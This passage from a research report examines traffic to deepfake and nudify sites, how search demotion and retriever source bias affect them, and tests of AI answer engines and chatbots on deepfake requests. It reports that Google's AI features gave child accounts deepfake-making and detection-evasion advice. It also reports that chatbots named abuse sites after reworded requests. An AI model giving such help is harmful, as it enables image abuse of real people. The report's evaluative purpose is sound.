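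ISD's breakdown has no row for AI chatbots, and its rows add up to the full 161 million visits. Chatbots sent 0.52% of visits to the 1,000 most popular websites in September 2026, according to locaihost data. At that rate, chatbots would have sent the ten tool sites about 840,000 visits in three months. The real figure could be much lower if chatbots refuse to recommend the tools.

The estimated totals vary even more than the shares. ISD estimated that 31 tool sites received 20.7 million visits in May 2025, with almost 4 million going to the largest. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites that October, up 4% in six months. For 2026, ISD found 181 sites with an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month, but had no traffic data for 21 of them.

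| Period | Source | Sites | Monthly estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Graphika, cited by ISD | 34 | Over 24 million unique visitors |
| May 2025 | ISD | 31 | 20.7 million visits |
| October 2025 | Indicator | 10 | Over 10 million visits |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | ISD | 10 | About 54 million visits |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | ISD | 181 | 40.1 million unique visitors |

These figures are not comparable enough to show growth over time. Two lists of ten leading sites, compiled only a few months apart, differ fivefold in traffic. ISD's 2026 list includes face-swap, photo and video tools that can make sexual images because they lack safeguards, so some of their visitors presumably had innocent purposes. Some figures count visits and others count visitors, and one visitor can make many visits. Adding up unique visitors across sites counts someone who tries five tools as five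 visitors.

Only Indicator's 4% rise was measured across a consistent set of sites, and it is small. The Fuller Project, a journalism organisation, wrote that the sites surged in popularity largely because of search engines, but it gave no traffic data. A share measured in a single month, such as Digitalt Ansvar's, cannot show a surge or its cause.

### Google's demotion in 2024

In May 2024, Google confirmed to Bloomberg that it was lowering deepfake pornography in its rankings. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lowers Search Rankings Of Deepfake Porn Sites* (2024) quotes Bloomberg's traffic figures from Similarweb. In the first ten days of May, desktop search traffic from the United States to the largest deepfake site was 21% lower than its average over the previous six months, and traffic to the second-largest was 25% lower.

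Both figures cover all search engines. If Google handled 80% to 90% of these searches, as it does for searches in general, and visits from other search engines did not change, visits from Google to the largest site fell by 23% to 26%.

The demoted sites still appeared in the results, and some victims' advocates called the change too little, too late, according to The Star's *Google moves deepfake porn sites lower in its search rankings* (2024). The largest site still got 60% of its traffic from search a month later.

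Higham gave Google's much bigger figure, a fall of over 70% in exposure to explicit image results, at the end of July. The two measurements have little in common, so they don't show that the demotion became three times as effective between May and July.

| | Falls of 21% and 25% | Fall of over 70% |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Search visits to two sites | Exposure to explicit image results from any site |
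| Which searches | All that led to those sites | Those naming a person and seeking explicit material |
| Search engines | All | Google |
| Place and device | United States, desktop | Not stated |
| Compared with | Previous six months | Not stated |
| Who measured it | Similarweb, by estimate | Google, from its own data |

Both could be right, because Google's figure leaves out general searches for deepfakes and searches for the site itself or for nudify tools. For example, if 30% of the largest site's search visits came from searches pairing a name with a request for fakes, and those visits fell by 70% while all other search visits held steady, total search visits would fall by 21% (0.3 × 70%).

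### Lost search visits and lost visitors

When a site loses search traffic, its total traffic falls by a smaller percentage. The largest site got 60% of its visits from search in June 2024. If demotion halved the search visits to a site with that share and nobody found another way in, total visits would fall by 30%. If a third of the lost visitors instead typed the address or followed a link from a forum, the total would fall by only 20%.

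| | Before demotion | No substitution | A third arrive another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search visits | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Other visits | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 80 |
| Fall in total | | 30% | 20% |

Demotion reduces total visits by a fraction s × d × (1 − r), where s is search's share of visits, d is the fraction of search visits it removes, and r is the fraction of those that return by another route. For the ten tool sites, where s is 0.25, halving search visits would cut total visits by 12.5% if none returned, or by about 8% if a third did.

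Search visits fall by half in both scenarios, so search traffic data alone, like Bloomberg's, cannot show which one occurred. Bloomberg's figures cover every search engine, so they do account for people who switched from Google to Bing. Nobody has published an estimate of r for abuse sites. It is probably high among regular users and low among people who were only curious. If so, demotion would mostly deter newcomers.

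Visitors may also move to a competing site. The demoted site would then lose all 30 visits while the number of people looking at deepfakes stayed the same. Similar switching may have happened among nudify tools in 2025. Indicator reported that one leading tool had 1.98 million visits in October, more than double its average for the previous December to May. Total traffic to the ten leading sites rose by only about 400,000 visits over roughly the same period. If that tool was among the ten, the other nine together must have lost visits.

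### Rival explanations

The six-month baseline for the May 2024 figures included January, when sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X and made news worldwide. Such coverage can lead people to search for the material. If searches brought a site 100 visits in each of five months and 160 in January, the average would be 110, and a return to 100 would look like a 9% fall even without demotion. Ten days is also a short period to measure.

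Still, the ranking change probably explains part of the fall. Google confirmed the change, and Search Engine Roundtable found that the largest site's visibility on Google dropped 11% between April and May, according to Semrush, a separate service that tracks rankings. Site closures cannot explain the fall, because the largest site stayed open for another year.

Site closures complicate any comparison that runs into 2025 or 2026. When the largest site shut down in May 2025, its search visits ended without any search engine acting. Seizures by American prosecutors in June and September 2026 had the same effect on other sites. Comparing total search traffic to deepfake sites in 2024 and 2026 would therefore wrongly attribute the decline from these closures to Google.

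Replacement sites create the opposite problem, because traffic that moves to them can seem to have vanished. ISD's 2025 study found sellers advertising new tools under the names of defunct ones, and its 2026 report describes operators who run several domains, apparently in case they lose one. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph*, based on monitoring between August 2025 and March 2026, calls the services "tenacious and adaptive". Similarweb needs a certain amount of traffic to model a site, so its estimates can miss new domains. If a site with 40,000 monthly visits closed and its users spread evenly over ten new addresses, each would have 4,000 visits, below the level that Similarweb displays.

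Advertising can hide the effect of demotion by bringing in new visitors. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted at least 4,431 such adverts on Meta's platforms from 4 December to early 2026, after more than 25,000 in 2025.

Search traffic has also fallen for sites that nobody has demoted. The marketing agency Growtika estimated that by January 2026 a group of technology publications had lost 58% of their combined American search traffic, measured from each one's peak. It attributes the loss to changes in how Google presents information. A deepfake site could have lost as much for the same reason, and an observer might have mistaken the loss for a penalty for harmful content. The overall decline in web traffic doesn't show how much of a site's loss to discount, because visits to sites outside the top 100 barely changed, as Southern (2026) reports in *Visits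 To The Top Million Websites Fell 12%, Data Shows*.

### What a better test would need

A better test would compare the demoted sites with similar sites that Google did not demote, such as pornography sites of the same size that do not specialise in fakes. Suppose search visits fell by 21% at the demoted sites and by 8% at the others. The demoted sites would have kept 0.79/0.92, or 86%, of the visits they would otherwise have had, so the demotion would have reduced their search visits by about 14%. Researchers would need weekly figures for several months before and after the change, and its exact date, which Google would have to supply.

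They would also need to track site operators instead of individual web addresses. ISD linked sites to common owners through matching icons, support email addresses and hosting, and the same clues could connect a closed site to its replacements. Adding up visits from all sources to all of an operator's sites would show how many of the lost search visitors came back.

The most reliable test would be for Google to introduce a demotion in some regions before others, as it did with the wording of its notice on searches for child abuse material. It could then use its logs to measure how many fewer people clicked through to abuse sites and how many searched again with different words. Deliberately leaving the sites higher in some regions would be hard to defend for long, but companies often take a few weeks to release a software change everywhere. Google's logs would not record who then typed in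 a site's address, so researchers would still need device records like Similarweb's to measure that.

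## What retrieval models favour and which sources AI search cites

Traffic figures describe people who click on links. An AI answer engine adds several stages of software between the search index and the reader, and each can let harmful material through, filter it out or make it more prominent. Researchers have tested several of these stages closely, mostly with ordinary text, everyday photographs and scam websites. Only a separate group of tests has used requests for deepfakes.

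### How an AI answer is assembled

When a parent asks an AI answer engine how pupils make fake nudes of their classmates, the engine first turns the question into its own searches, a step called query fan-out. It could search for legal advice, or for the names of popular apps, which would probably bring up the tools themselves. A company can also refuse at this stage, as Microsoft does when its classifiers flag a prompt in Bing's AI search. Refusals that depend on particular words are unreliable. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng et al., 2025) reports that two Chinese engines, Doubao and Kimi, refused some bare keywords about gambling and pornography but answered full questions on the same subjects.

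The engine then retrieves candidate pages. Older, term-based software counts the words that a query and a page share. A neural retriever turns the query and each page into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With two-number embeddings, a query at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against a page at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 against a page at (1, 0). Pages about the same thing get similar embeddings, so a neural retriever could find a nudify tool whose site avoids the usual words for one, even if the engine blocked those words.

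AI search may still cite a page that has been demoted, though a delisted page should be out of its reach. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI answer engines with the first pages of Google and Bing. Of all the domains collected, 37% came up only in AI answers. Some of those domains may have ranked lower in ordinary search, and others may have come from searches that the engines wrote themselves. Pushing a tool onto Google's third page hides it from most people who read a list of links, but an AI engine that reads further down the list could still cite it.

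The engine then reranks the candidates, often with a slower model that compares the query with each page more carefully. This is a convenient point to apply a harm penalty because the list is now short enough to check every page.

The engine passes only selected passages to the model that writes the answer, so context can be lost. A news report might describe the harm done to a victim in ten paragraphs and name the tool in one. If the engine has rewritten the parent's question as a search for app names, the best-matching passage is the one with the name. Language models that choose between passages may also favour machine-written ones. In *AIs Favoring AIs*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models choose between products, and between academic papers, based on descriptions written by people or by language models. The models tended to choose the items with machine-written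 descriptions.

The writing model can then refuse, leave out a tool or add a warning. This is the last good chance to catch what the earlier stages missed, but it is not a dependable filter. *SafeSearch* tested search agents built from 17 language models against 300 simulated risks. In one setting, the most affected model gave unsafe answers in 90.5% of attacks. Reminding models to be careful did not reliably help. Luo and colleagues put up a real website for an invented subject, then a fake "official" one three weeks later. With each of the eight language models they tested, the search engine Perplexity treated the fake as authentic and warned users about the real site. A nudify tool that describes itself as safe and consensual might get the same uncritical treatment.

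Finally, the engine attaches citations. Luo and colleagues distinguish links cited beside a sentence from a longer list of sources that opens only on a click. A harmful page in that list probably gets little attention, while a link beside a confidently worded sentence is one click away and looks like a recommendation. *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, by Dai, Cao and colleagues, found that language models consistently cited left-leaning news sources more often than right-leaning ones.

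Zhang and colleagues found that 82% of Grok's responses and 38% of Gemini's cited no websites. If such a response names a nudify tool, the tool gets exposure but does not appear in any count of cited pages, so an auditor also has to read the answers themselves.

Which pages an AI search engine cites can matter more than which it retrieves. When Luo and colleagues tested searches built around malicious websites, ChatGPT's search retrieved an average of 3.04 dangerous addresses per query but cited only 13.2% of them, or about 0.4 per query. Perplexity's paid version cited 70.7% of the dangerous addresses it retrieved. At that rate, an engine that retrieved half as many as ChatGPT would still put about 1.1 dangerous links in each answer. Doubao cited 67.6%, but attached warnings to most of them.

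### Source bias in text retrieval

Nudify sellers can use AI to write promotional articles cheaply, so it matters whether the retrieval stage favours machine-written text. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai et al., 2023) examined this question for neural retrievers in general. The researchers had a language model rewrite each human-written text in a collection, then compared how the retrievers ranked the two versions. The retrievers tended to rank the AI version higher, which the researchers named source bias. They suggested that AI-written texts are easier to match with a query because their meaning is more focused and contains less noise.

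In the largest recent test of this effect, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human passages with AI versions. The datasets covered ordinary subjects, such as scientific claims, financial questions, COVID-19 research and encyclopaedia facts, and none covered abuse material.

They measured exposure with the same logarithmic discount used earlier for harmful results. For the top five places, they subtracted the AI passages' share of exposure from the human passages' share. A score of −0.1 means AI passages got 55% of the exposure and human passages 45%.

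The results depended on how developers trained the retriever. Five of the models learned mainly from relevance labels, which are large sets of queries paired with passages marked as relevant. They favoured AI text in all 70 combinations of model and dataset, and 61 of the differences were statistically significant. The scores ran from −0.010 to −0.340, which means AI text got between just over 50% and 67% of the exposure. AI passages got between 55% and 58% on the five datasets for which Huang and colleagues give averages.

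The other eight models showed no common pattern. One general-purpose model, GTE, favoured AI text on 13 of the 14 datasets, while another, BCE, favoured human text on 12. SimCSE, trained without relevance labels, favoured human text on 13. Source bias is therefore not inherent to neural retrieval, although the earlier paper's title implied that it was.

Huang and colleagues then trained three of the unlabelled models on MS MARCO, a large set of labelled web search questions, and all three shifted towards AI text. On MS MARCO, the share of SimCSE's exposure that went to human passages fell from 69% to 47% after the training. Because the underlying model stayed the same, this is good evidence that the training caused the shift.

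*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) supports the same view. It compared untrained and trained retrievers on human and AI versions of two datasets, one of scientific claims and one of general questions. Before training on relevance labels, the retrievers had no uniform preference for AI text.

According to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), term-based retrieval models have no general bias towards AI text, but they do favour it when an AI has phrased the query, because the two use similar words. An AI answer engine that rewrites users' questions could therefore favour AI-written pages, even if its retriever treats human and AI text equally when people type their own searches.

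### Why retrievers might prefer AI text

Wang, Dai and colleagues offered an explanation in *Perplexity Trap* (2025). Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives each word in a passage a 1 in 20 chance of coming next, the passage has a perplexity of 20. More predictable passages have lower perplexity. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because language models choose likely words.

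Many retrievers begin as language models that learn to fill in hidden words. A model's error on a document in this task is in effect the document's perplexity. Developers then retrain the same network to score relevance. Wang and colleagues argue that because the two tasks are related, the retrained model overrates documents it finds easy to predict.

Huang and colleagues put more of the blame on the training data. In MS MARCO, passages marked as relevant are more predictable than the rest of the collection, and AI-written passages are more predictable than human ones. A retriever that learns to treat predictable text as relevant will therefore score AI text higher, even when it adds nothing to the answer.

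Researchers tested the effect of changing the irrelevant passages that a retriever sees in training. When those passages were relevant to other questions, they were as fluent as the relevant ones, and the average score was −0.023, equivalent to AI text getting 51% of the exposure. When they came from the wider collection, the average was −0.109, or 55%. The fairer method also made the retriever less accurate, so a company using it would have to accept somewhat less relevant results.

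Perplexity explains at most about 0.1% of the variation in page scores. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, its correlation with the score was between −0.021 and −0.033. It could still affect which of two versions of the same passage ranks higher, but it will rarely lift a poor match above a good one. Huang and colleagues call relevance training a plausible contributor to source bias but do not claim it is the only cause.

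Engineers can also remove some of the bias after training. Huang and colleagues found that the difference between the embedding of an AI passage and that of its human counterpart points in much the same direction whatever the subject. They call that direction n and subtract the part of each page's embedding v that lies along it:

v′ = v − (v · n)n

If n is (1, 0) and a page's embedding is (0.3, 0.8), the corrected embedding is (0, 0.8). The correction cut the average bias of the five retrievers by 33% to 90%. Applying it would take only one small calculation per page.

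The effect on abuse material is probably modest. If an AI-written promotional article about nudify tools and a human-written news report matched a query equally well, the averages above suggest that the promotional article would get about 55% to 58% of their combined exposure. Moving a page from third place to first doubles its exposure, so how far a company demotes harmful pages would usually matter far more. The retrievers tested are also research models, and commercial engines add many other signals. The bias could still add up if sellers publish hundreds of AI-written articles that each get a small advantage.

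### Source bias in image retrieval

Image search raises the concern more directly, because AI makes the harmful item itself. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Relevance Bias*, started from Flickr30k and MSCOCO, two standard collections of photographs with five captions each. For each photograph, they had GPT-3.5 merge the captions into one description, used an image generator to make several pictures from it, and kept the picture most similar to the original. They then mixed the real and AI images and had six retrieval models search them by caption.

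Five human raters compared the real and AI images for each caption. On Flickr30k they judged the real image more relevant in 46% of cases, the AI image in 14%, and the two equal in 40%. If the models ranked images by relevance as people judge it, real photographs should have ranked higher.

Most of the models rank AI images higher instead, though by very different amounts. The table shows how often each model ranked the matching image first on Flickr30k, separately for real and AI images.

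| Model | Score for real images | Score for AI images |
|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 5.44 | 37.61 |
| NAAF | 13.40 | 17.04 |
| VSE | 16.18 | 19.59 |
| ViLT | 17.53 | 20.04 |
| ALIGN | 21.92 | 25.48 |
| BEIT-3 | 24.37 | 24.40 |

FLAVA scored AI images about seven times as high as real ones, while BEIT-3 gave both nearly the same score. The other four models scored AI images 14% to 27% higher. A company can avoid most of the problem by choosing a different model, which an average across the six would hide.

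Xu and colleagues also replaced a growing share of the real training photographs with AI images. The retrained model's bias toward AI images grew with that share. They warn of a cycle in which AI images rank higher, enter the next round of training data and then rank higher still.

To correct this, they penalised the model during training whenever it scored an AI image above the matching real one. Applying the penalty to about half of those cases cut the gap in first-place scores from about 10% to 1.4%. Applying it to all of them put real images far ahead. The model also became slightly better at finding real photographs. A company can therefore largely choose the balance between real and AI images.

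Such a correction would be a crude defence against deepfakes because it adjusts rankings according to how an image was made, regardless of consent. It would demote a harmless AI illustration as much as a fake nude, and leave a covert photograph of a real woman at the top.

The results may not apply to deepfakes. Xu and colleagues generated whole pictures of everyday scenes from captions, whereas a face swap or a nudified photograph keeps much of an original image and may not carry the same hidden signal. Their queries described scenes, but the searches that hurt victims usually contain a name, and in those the words around an image on its page may count for more than the image itself. Researchers could check whether the results hold for face swaps without using abuse material, by swapping faces in clothed, consensual photographs and running the same comparison.

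### Malicious addresses in AI answers

A biased retriever does not necessarily lead to harmful citations, so the finished answers need testing too. Luo and colleagues first released their study in February 2025 and revised it that summer. They collected addresses from three databases of dangerous websites, checked them by hand, and drew a sample of 100. Most covered familiar subjects, such as popular software, streaming services and cryptocurrency.

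A language model produced five keywords from each site's title and headings, then turned them into a natural question. The researchers submitted both the keywords and the question to seven AI answer engines: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot, TextCortex, Grok, Doubao and Kimi. They found that 47% of the responses contained some risk and 34% cited harmful content directly in the answer.

The engines differed widely. With keyword queries, Grok cited a malicious address without warning in 41 of 100 responses, TextCortex in 34 and Kimi in 32. Natural questions were usually safer. ChatGPT gave no malicious address in 39 responses to keyword queries and in 60 responses to questions. Pasting an address into the chat was riskier, because most engines simply summarised the page. When the researchers pasted into Grok 49 addresses that had appeared only in its list of sources, it cited 48 of them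 in its answers.

The researchers also designed a filter that checks an answer before the user sees it. In the February version, it mislabelled about 34% of harmless addresses as dangerous. The published version used a newer model to read each page's code. In a test on 204 working addresses, it caught 67 of the 83 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 13 of the 121 harmless ones. That error rate matches the 10.7% of available information that the paper says is lost to filtering.

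Another detector caught all 83 malicious addresses but also flagged 83 of the 121 harmless ones. Instructing a language model to remove dangerous content, with no detector, dealt with 17 of the 46 harmful answers in the test, while the complete filter dealt with 36.

In everyday use, even the improved filter would flag mostly harmless addresses, because malicious ones are far rarer there than in the test, where they made up about 41%. Suppose 350 of every 100,000 addresses are malicious, about the rate that Zhang and colleagues measured among cited domains. With the same error rates, the filter would catch about 280 of them and wrongly flag about 10,700 harmless ones. Only about 1 in 40 flagged addresses would be malicious, well below the 10% removal threshold in the earlier example, so a warning would suit these pages better than removal.

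Luo and colleagues also ran 40 new queries on the AI engines and on Google and Bing with their safe-search filters on. Google and Bing each returned malicious addresses for more queries than any AI engine did. However, the researchers had already reported the malicious addresses to the AI companies, which had begun to fix the problem.

The comparison also favoured the AI engines because it counted queries with at least one malicious link, and an ordinary results page had about 18 links on average while an AI answer had about five. If 2% of links were malicious in both, about 30% of the ordinary pages would contain at least one, compared with about 10% of the AI answers. Users of the AI engines still see fewer dangerous links, but the result does not show that the engines choose their sources more carefully.

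### Malicious sites in everyday searches

Zhang and colleagues started instead from what people commonly search for. Between 16 July and 10 August 2025 they gathered 55,936 queries, made up of trending topics in the United States from Google and X, questions Google suggested in response to those topics, and a set of controversial questions. They ran the queries on ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot Search, as well as ordinary Google and Bing.

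They checked every domain with VirusTotal, which combines reports from 97 security companies, and called a domain malicious if at least two companies flagged it. They report 439 malicious domains among 125,555 (0.35%) in the main text, but 646 under the same rule in an appendix, which would be 0.51%. Malicious domains were rare by either count.

| Engine | Malicious share of cited domains | Malicious domains per response |
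|---|---|---|
| Google, ordinary | 0.23% | 1.05 |
| Bing, ordinary | 0.42% | 1.33 |
| Perplexity | 0.23% | 1.02 |
| Google AI Mode | 0.25% | 1.07 |
| Gemini | 0.26% | 1.56 |
| ChatGPT | 0.32% | 1.01 |
| Copilot | 0.34% | 1.03 |
| Grok | 0.34% | 1.11 |

Each AI engine's share of malicious domains was either level with Google's or between Google's and Bing's. Gemini was the only AI engine to exceed both search engines, and it did so only in the average number of malicious domains per response.

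That average cannot cover all responses. AI answers in the study cited 3.4 domains on average, and if about 0.3% of those were malicious, the average across all answers would be about 0.01 malicious domains. The figures above 1 must therefore cover only responses with at least one malicious domain. Gemini's bad answers contained 1.56 malicious domains on average, but this does not mean that Gemini gave bad answers more often.

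AI answers also contain fewer dangerous links in total because they contain fewer links. If the percentages apply to individual citations, 1,000 AI answers would contain about ten malicious domains, compared with about 17 in 1,000 pages of Google results and 31 in 1,000 pages of Bing results. But readers may trust a cited source more than one link among ten, so the ten malicious citations could lead to as many visits as the 17 malicious Google results.

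When the same query led engines to malicious domains, they mostly returned the same ones. Zhang and colleagues measured this overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. On this measure, 85% of engine pairs averaged above 0.5. The engines overlapped less in which queries returned malicious domains, with a similarity below 0.4.

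Several AI engines rely on Google's or Bing's index, which would explain much of this. It suggests that removing a site from one index can protect users of several products, which strengthens the case for automatically delisting seized deepfake domains. Some engines use their own crawlers, so removals by Google and Microsoft would not cover every engine.

Zhang and colleagues also found that AI engines other than ChatGPT tended to cite less popular sites than Google did. The pages these engines cited were easier to read and more clearly structured than ordinary results, and the sites had more outgoing links. A list of "the best apps", with short entries, headings and links to every tool, has these features. The differences were small, though, and harmless pages such as a list of local libraries can have the same features.

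### Why the two studies disagree

| | Luo and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 known malicious sites | Trending topics, related questions and controversial questions |
| Labelling | People, with help from threat databases | At least two of 97 security companies |
| Unit counted | Responses | Domains |
| Main result | 34% cited harmful content | 0.23% to 0.34% of AI engines' cited domains were malicious |
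| Against ordinary search | AI engines safer on 40 queries, after the companies had warning | AI engines about level with Google and Bing |

The two main results measure different things. Converted to the same unit, Zhang and colleagues' figure is about one malicious citation per 100 answers, still far below Luo and colleagues' 34%. The choice of queries probably explains most of the remaining gap. Luo and colleagues took their keywords from the malicious sites, so each query closely matched a site they already knew to be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues asked mainly about entertainment, society and sport, where a dangerous site competes with thousands of legitimate ones.

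The results are compatible. If 3% of everyday searches carried the same risk as those in the first study and the rest carried none, about 1% of all answers would cite something harmful. With abuse material, someone who searches for a nudify tool resembles Luo and colleagues' users, because the query matches the harmful pages, while someone who asks about a film star's career is closer to Zhang and colleagues' users. An average over all searches would make the risk look negligible even if nearly every deliberate search succeeded.

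Zhang and colleagues cite the February version of the other study as evidence that AI engines link to malicious sites more often than ordinary search does, but the published version found that they do so less often. Both studies tested models that the companies have since replaced, so the rates for any particular product are probably out of date.

### Malware as a stand-in for abuse material

Security companies look for sites that attack visitors by stealing passwords or installing malware. A nudify site can work as advertised and harm only the woman in the photograph, so there would be no reason for VirusTotal to flag it. A search engine could therefore score zero on both studies' measures and still recommend nudify sites in every answer.

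Searchers also want different things. Someone looking for a streaming service doesn't want a fake one, so removing fakes makes the answer both safer and more relevant. Removing nudify tools makes the answer safer but less relevant to someone looking for one. A warning that a site will steal their money gives users a reason to leave, but a warning that a tool makes fake nudes only confirms to people seeking one that they have found it.

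AI companies can also check addresses against databases of phishing and malware sites. No comparable database of adult deepfake sites appears to exist, so AI engines may filter abuse sites less well than malware. But developers train language models to refuse sexual requests about real people, and a phishing page disguised as a bank gives a model no such cue. These differences have opposite effects, so we cannot use a measured rate for malware to estimate, even roughly, the rate for abuse material.

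Counting domains works particularly poorly for the kinds of abuse that name audits found. Cornell University's domain would pass a security check despite the spam Dismislab found there, and a gateway page probably would too.

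## Tests of AI answers on deepfake requests

Security scanners do not flag sites for making fake nudes, so researchers have to ask AI answer engines about deepfakes and check whether the replies point to such sites. Very few have published the results. The largest test covers Google's two AI search features on children's accounts. The others are a short trial of three unnamed chatbots and a news investigation from January 2024.

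### Google's AI features on children's accounts

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, tested Google's AI Overview and AI Mode from 19 May to 1 July 2026. AI Overview writes a summary above the ordinary results, while AI Mode is a chatbot inside Google Search that remembers earlier questions in the same session. The researchers used accounts for an 11-year-old, with settings managed by a parent account, and for a 15-year-old without active supervision. Google's SafeSearch filter was on throughout. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) combines the results for the two ages because it found no meaningful difference between the two sets.

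Of the 2,624 test interactions, 132 (about 5%) concerned deepfakes and other synthetic media. The rest covered subjects such as mental health, homework and history. Common Sense Media expects a safe product to explain the law, support detection and direct victims to help, but refuse to help anyone make harmful fakes or hide them.

After a series of searches about harms to young people, including sextortion (blackmail over intimate images) and fake nudes, both features gave practical advice on making deepfakes. They listed steps, named and ranked software, suggested ways to make the result more convincing and cited YouTube tutorials. They did this more consistently when the researchers presented the request as schoolwork. Both also gave instructions for cloning a person's voice, and AI Mode's answer included no warning about misuse. Both features also gave the child accounts advice on avoiding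 deepfake detection.

Testers posing as victims got much less help. When they wrote that someone had made or shared intimate images of them, AI Overview often gave no answer, only a list of links. When the features did answer, they listed British and Australian organisations alongside American ones, although the testers' accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area. They sometimes gave the wrong number for the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American group that supports victims.

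Google may be withholding AI answers from searches that sound sexual, which would explain this contrast. For *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), researchers searched Google for the titles of 1,000 Reddit posts, half of them from adult forums. An AI Overview appeared for 57% of the ordinary titles and 38% of the adult ones. The researchers think the adult titles that got an answer read like ordinary questions. If Google does filter this way, a victim who plainly describes a fake nude would get no AI answer, while someone asking how to swap faces in a video would get one. Common Sense Media did not test this explanation.

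### What the test leaves open

Common Sense Media gives no failure rate for synthetic media, only a verdict of "fail" on deepfakes and some examples. For mental health, it does give rates: on the 214 prompts per feature that called for a helpline or medical referral, AI Overview supplied one 58% of the time and AI Mode 77%. Common Sense Media rates a severe harm unacceptable if it happens at "meaningful frequency", and outsiders cannot check that without knowing the frequency.

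The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the total of 132 combines both features and both kinds of account. If the researchers ran each prompt once on every combination, there were 33 different prompts. These covered six areas, from definitions and the law to political misinformation, so an even split would leave five or six for each. The statement that both features gave deepfake advice would be true whether there were two bad answers or 40.

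A failure rate would not show how many children see such answers. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026) describes the assessment as a stress test that did not measure this.

It is also unclear how closely the recommended software relates to abuse. One example in The Star's *Google search AI poses 'unacceptable risk' to kids, report finds* (2026) concerns tools for swapping faces in videos. Such tools can put a classmate's face into pornography, but people also use them to put a friend into a film scene. The test therefore shows that Google's features recommended software that can produce synthetic abuse material, but not that they named nudify tools.

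The effect of the earlier searches is also uncertain. AI Mode carries context through a session, so earlier related questions could have changed its replies. But Common Sense Media says AI Overview generates a fresh response to each search, so AI Overview's lapse may have had more to do with how the researchers worded the later searches.

Earlier searches made AI Mode's answer safer in another part of the test. After searches about extreme weight loss, a tester asked about a red mark on their knuckles. AI Mode identified it as a sign of repeated vomiting and urged emergency care, while AI Overview suggested skin conditions. In the deepfake test, the earlier searches about harm to young people could have been a similar warning, but AI Mode still helped with the request.

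### Google's reply and the institute's funding

Google said the assessment used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" that do not reflect how people use Search. *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (Grabenstein, 2026) reports that Google also could not reproduce or verify many of the responses. *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids* (Klein, 2026) reports that Google told Education Week its own testing produced better answers.

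The complaint about ambiguity fits the mental health prompts best, because someone who feels like a burden to their family may or may not be suicidal. Someone who asks for the best software to make a deepfake clearly wants that software, even if their purpose is unknown. The complaint that the queries were contrived is stronger, since Common Sense Media itself describes part of its approach as "simple adversarial framing". Still, children use Google for schoolwork, so they could plausibly ask for help with a school project about deepfakes.

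Google's failure to reproduce the responses could have several causes. AI answers vary, and 43% of the history questions that the researchers repeated word for word got materially different replies. Google also saw a draft before publication and told Common Sense Media that it had made changes to address some of the prompts. If it made those changes before trying to reproduce the responses, its failure would be weak evidence about the original test. Common Sense Media had not checked the changes when it published. It asked Google to retest every three months and publish the results, which would show whether the fixes cover differently worded requests.

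Google also pointed out that parents can turn Search off, but that removes the ordinary results too, and no setting removes only the AI answers. Users can choose a "web" filter that shows only links, but Grabenstein notes that it is available only after a search, when AI Overview has already appeared. By November, the dispute had moved on to schools that keep AI switched off. LAist's *Why is Google cutting off search from AI-free schools?* (2026) reported that Google's plan to cut off these schools' access to Search had frustrated some parents and educators.

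Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran the test, takes money from companies whose products it reviews. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) names Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation as funders and says the institute currently receives nothing from Google. OpenAI's ChatGPT competes with Google Search, so a funder could benefit from a harsh verdict on Google. The institute says its funders have no role in testing or scoring, and Common Sense Media has also criticised ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The lack of a published failure rate is a bigger weakness than the funding, because published counts would let others check the verdict, whoever funded the test.

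### Tests of other chatbots

Alice, a company that sells safety services to AI developers, published a smaller test in May 2026. Gibson (2026), in *Your AI didn't generate the deepfake*, put the same series of questions, without logging in, to three widely used chatbots, which she calls A, B and C. She began with general questions about deepfakes, then asked directly about nudify tools, and ended with a reworded request.

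| Chatbot | General questions | Direct question about nudify tools | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Named face-swap tools, including one popular in forums for fake intimate images | Declined | Named abuse sites |
| B | Named face-swap tools, and listed the same one when asked for more | Declined | Gave search terms that led to the sites |
| C | Named face-swap tools, including the same one | Declined, but its source list linked to three nudify tools | Named abuse sites |

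All three chatbots refused to answer the most explicit question but revealed more in response to less explicit ones. Gibson entered the search terms from chatbot B's answer into an ordinary search engine and found the same sites on the first page. An automatic check for site names or web addresses would not have flagged that answer.

The chatbots had recommended ten apps and, when asked about them later, described seven as unsafe or unethical. Developers might therefore catch some bad recommendations by having the model assess each tool before naming it. The later question may have prompted the chatbots to find fault, so developers would also need to test this check on harmless software.

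Chatbot C refused the direct question in its text but still gave a referral in its citations, probably because the developer had applied its rules only to the text.

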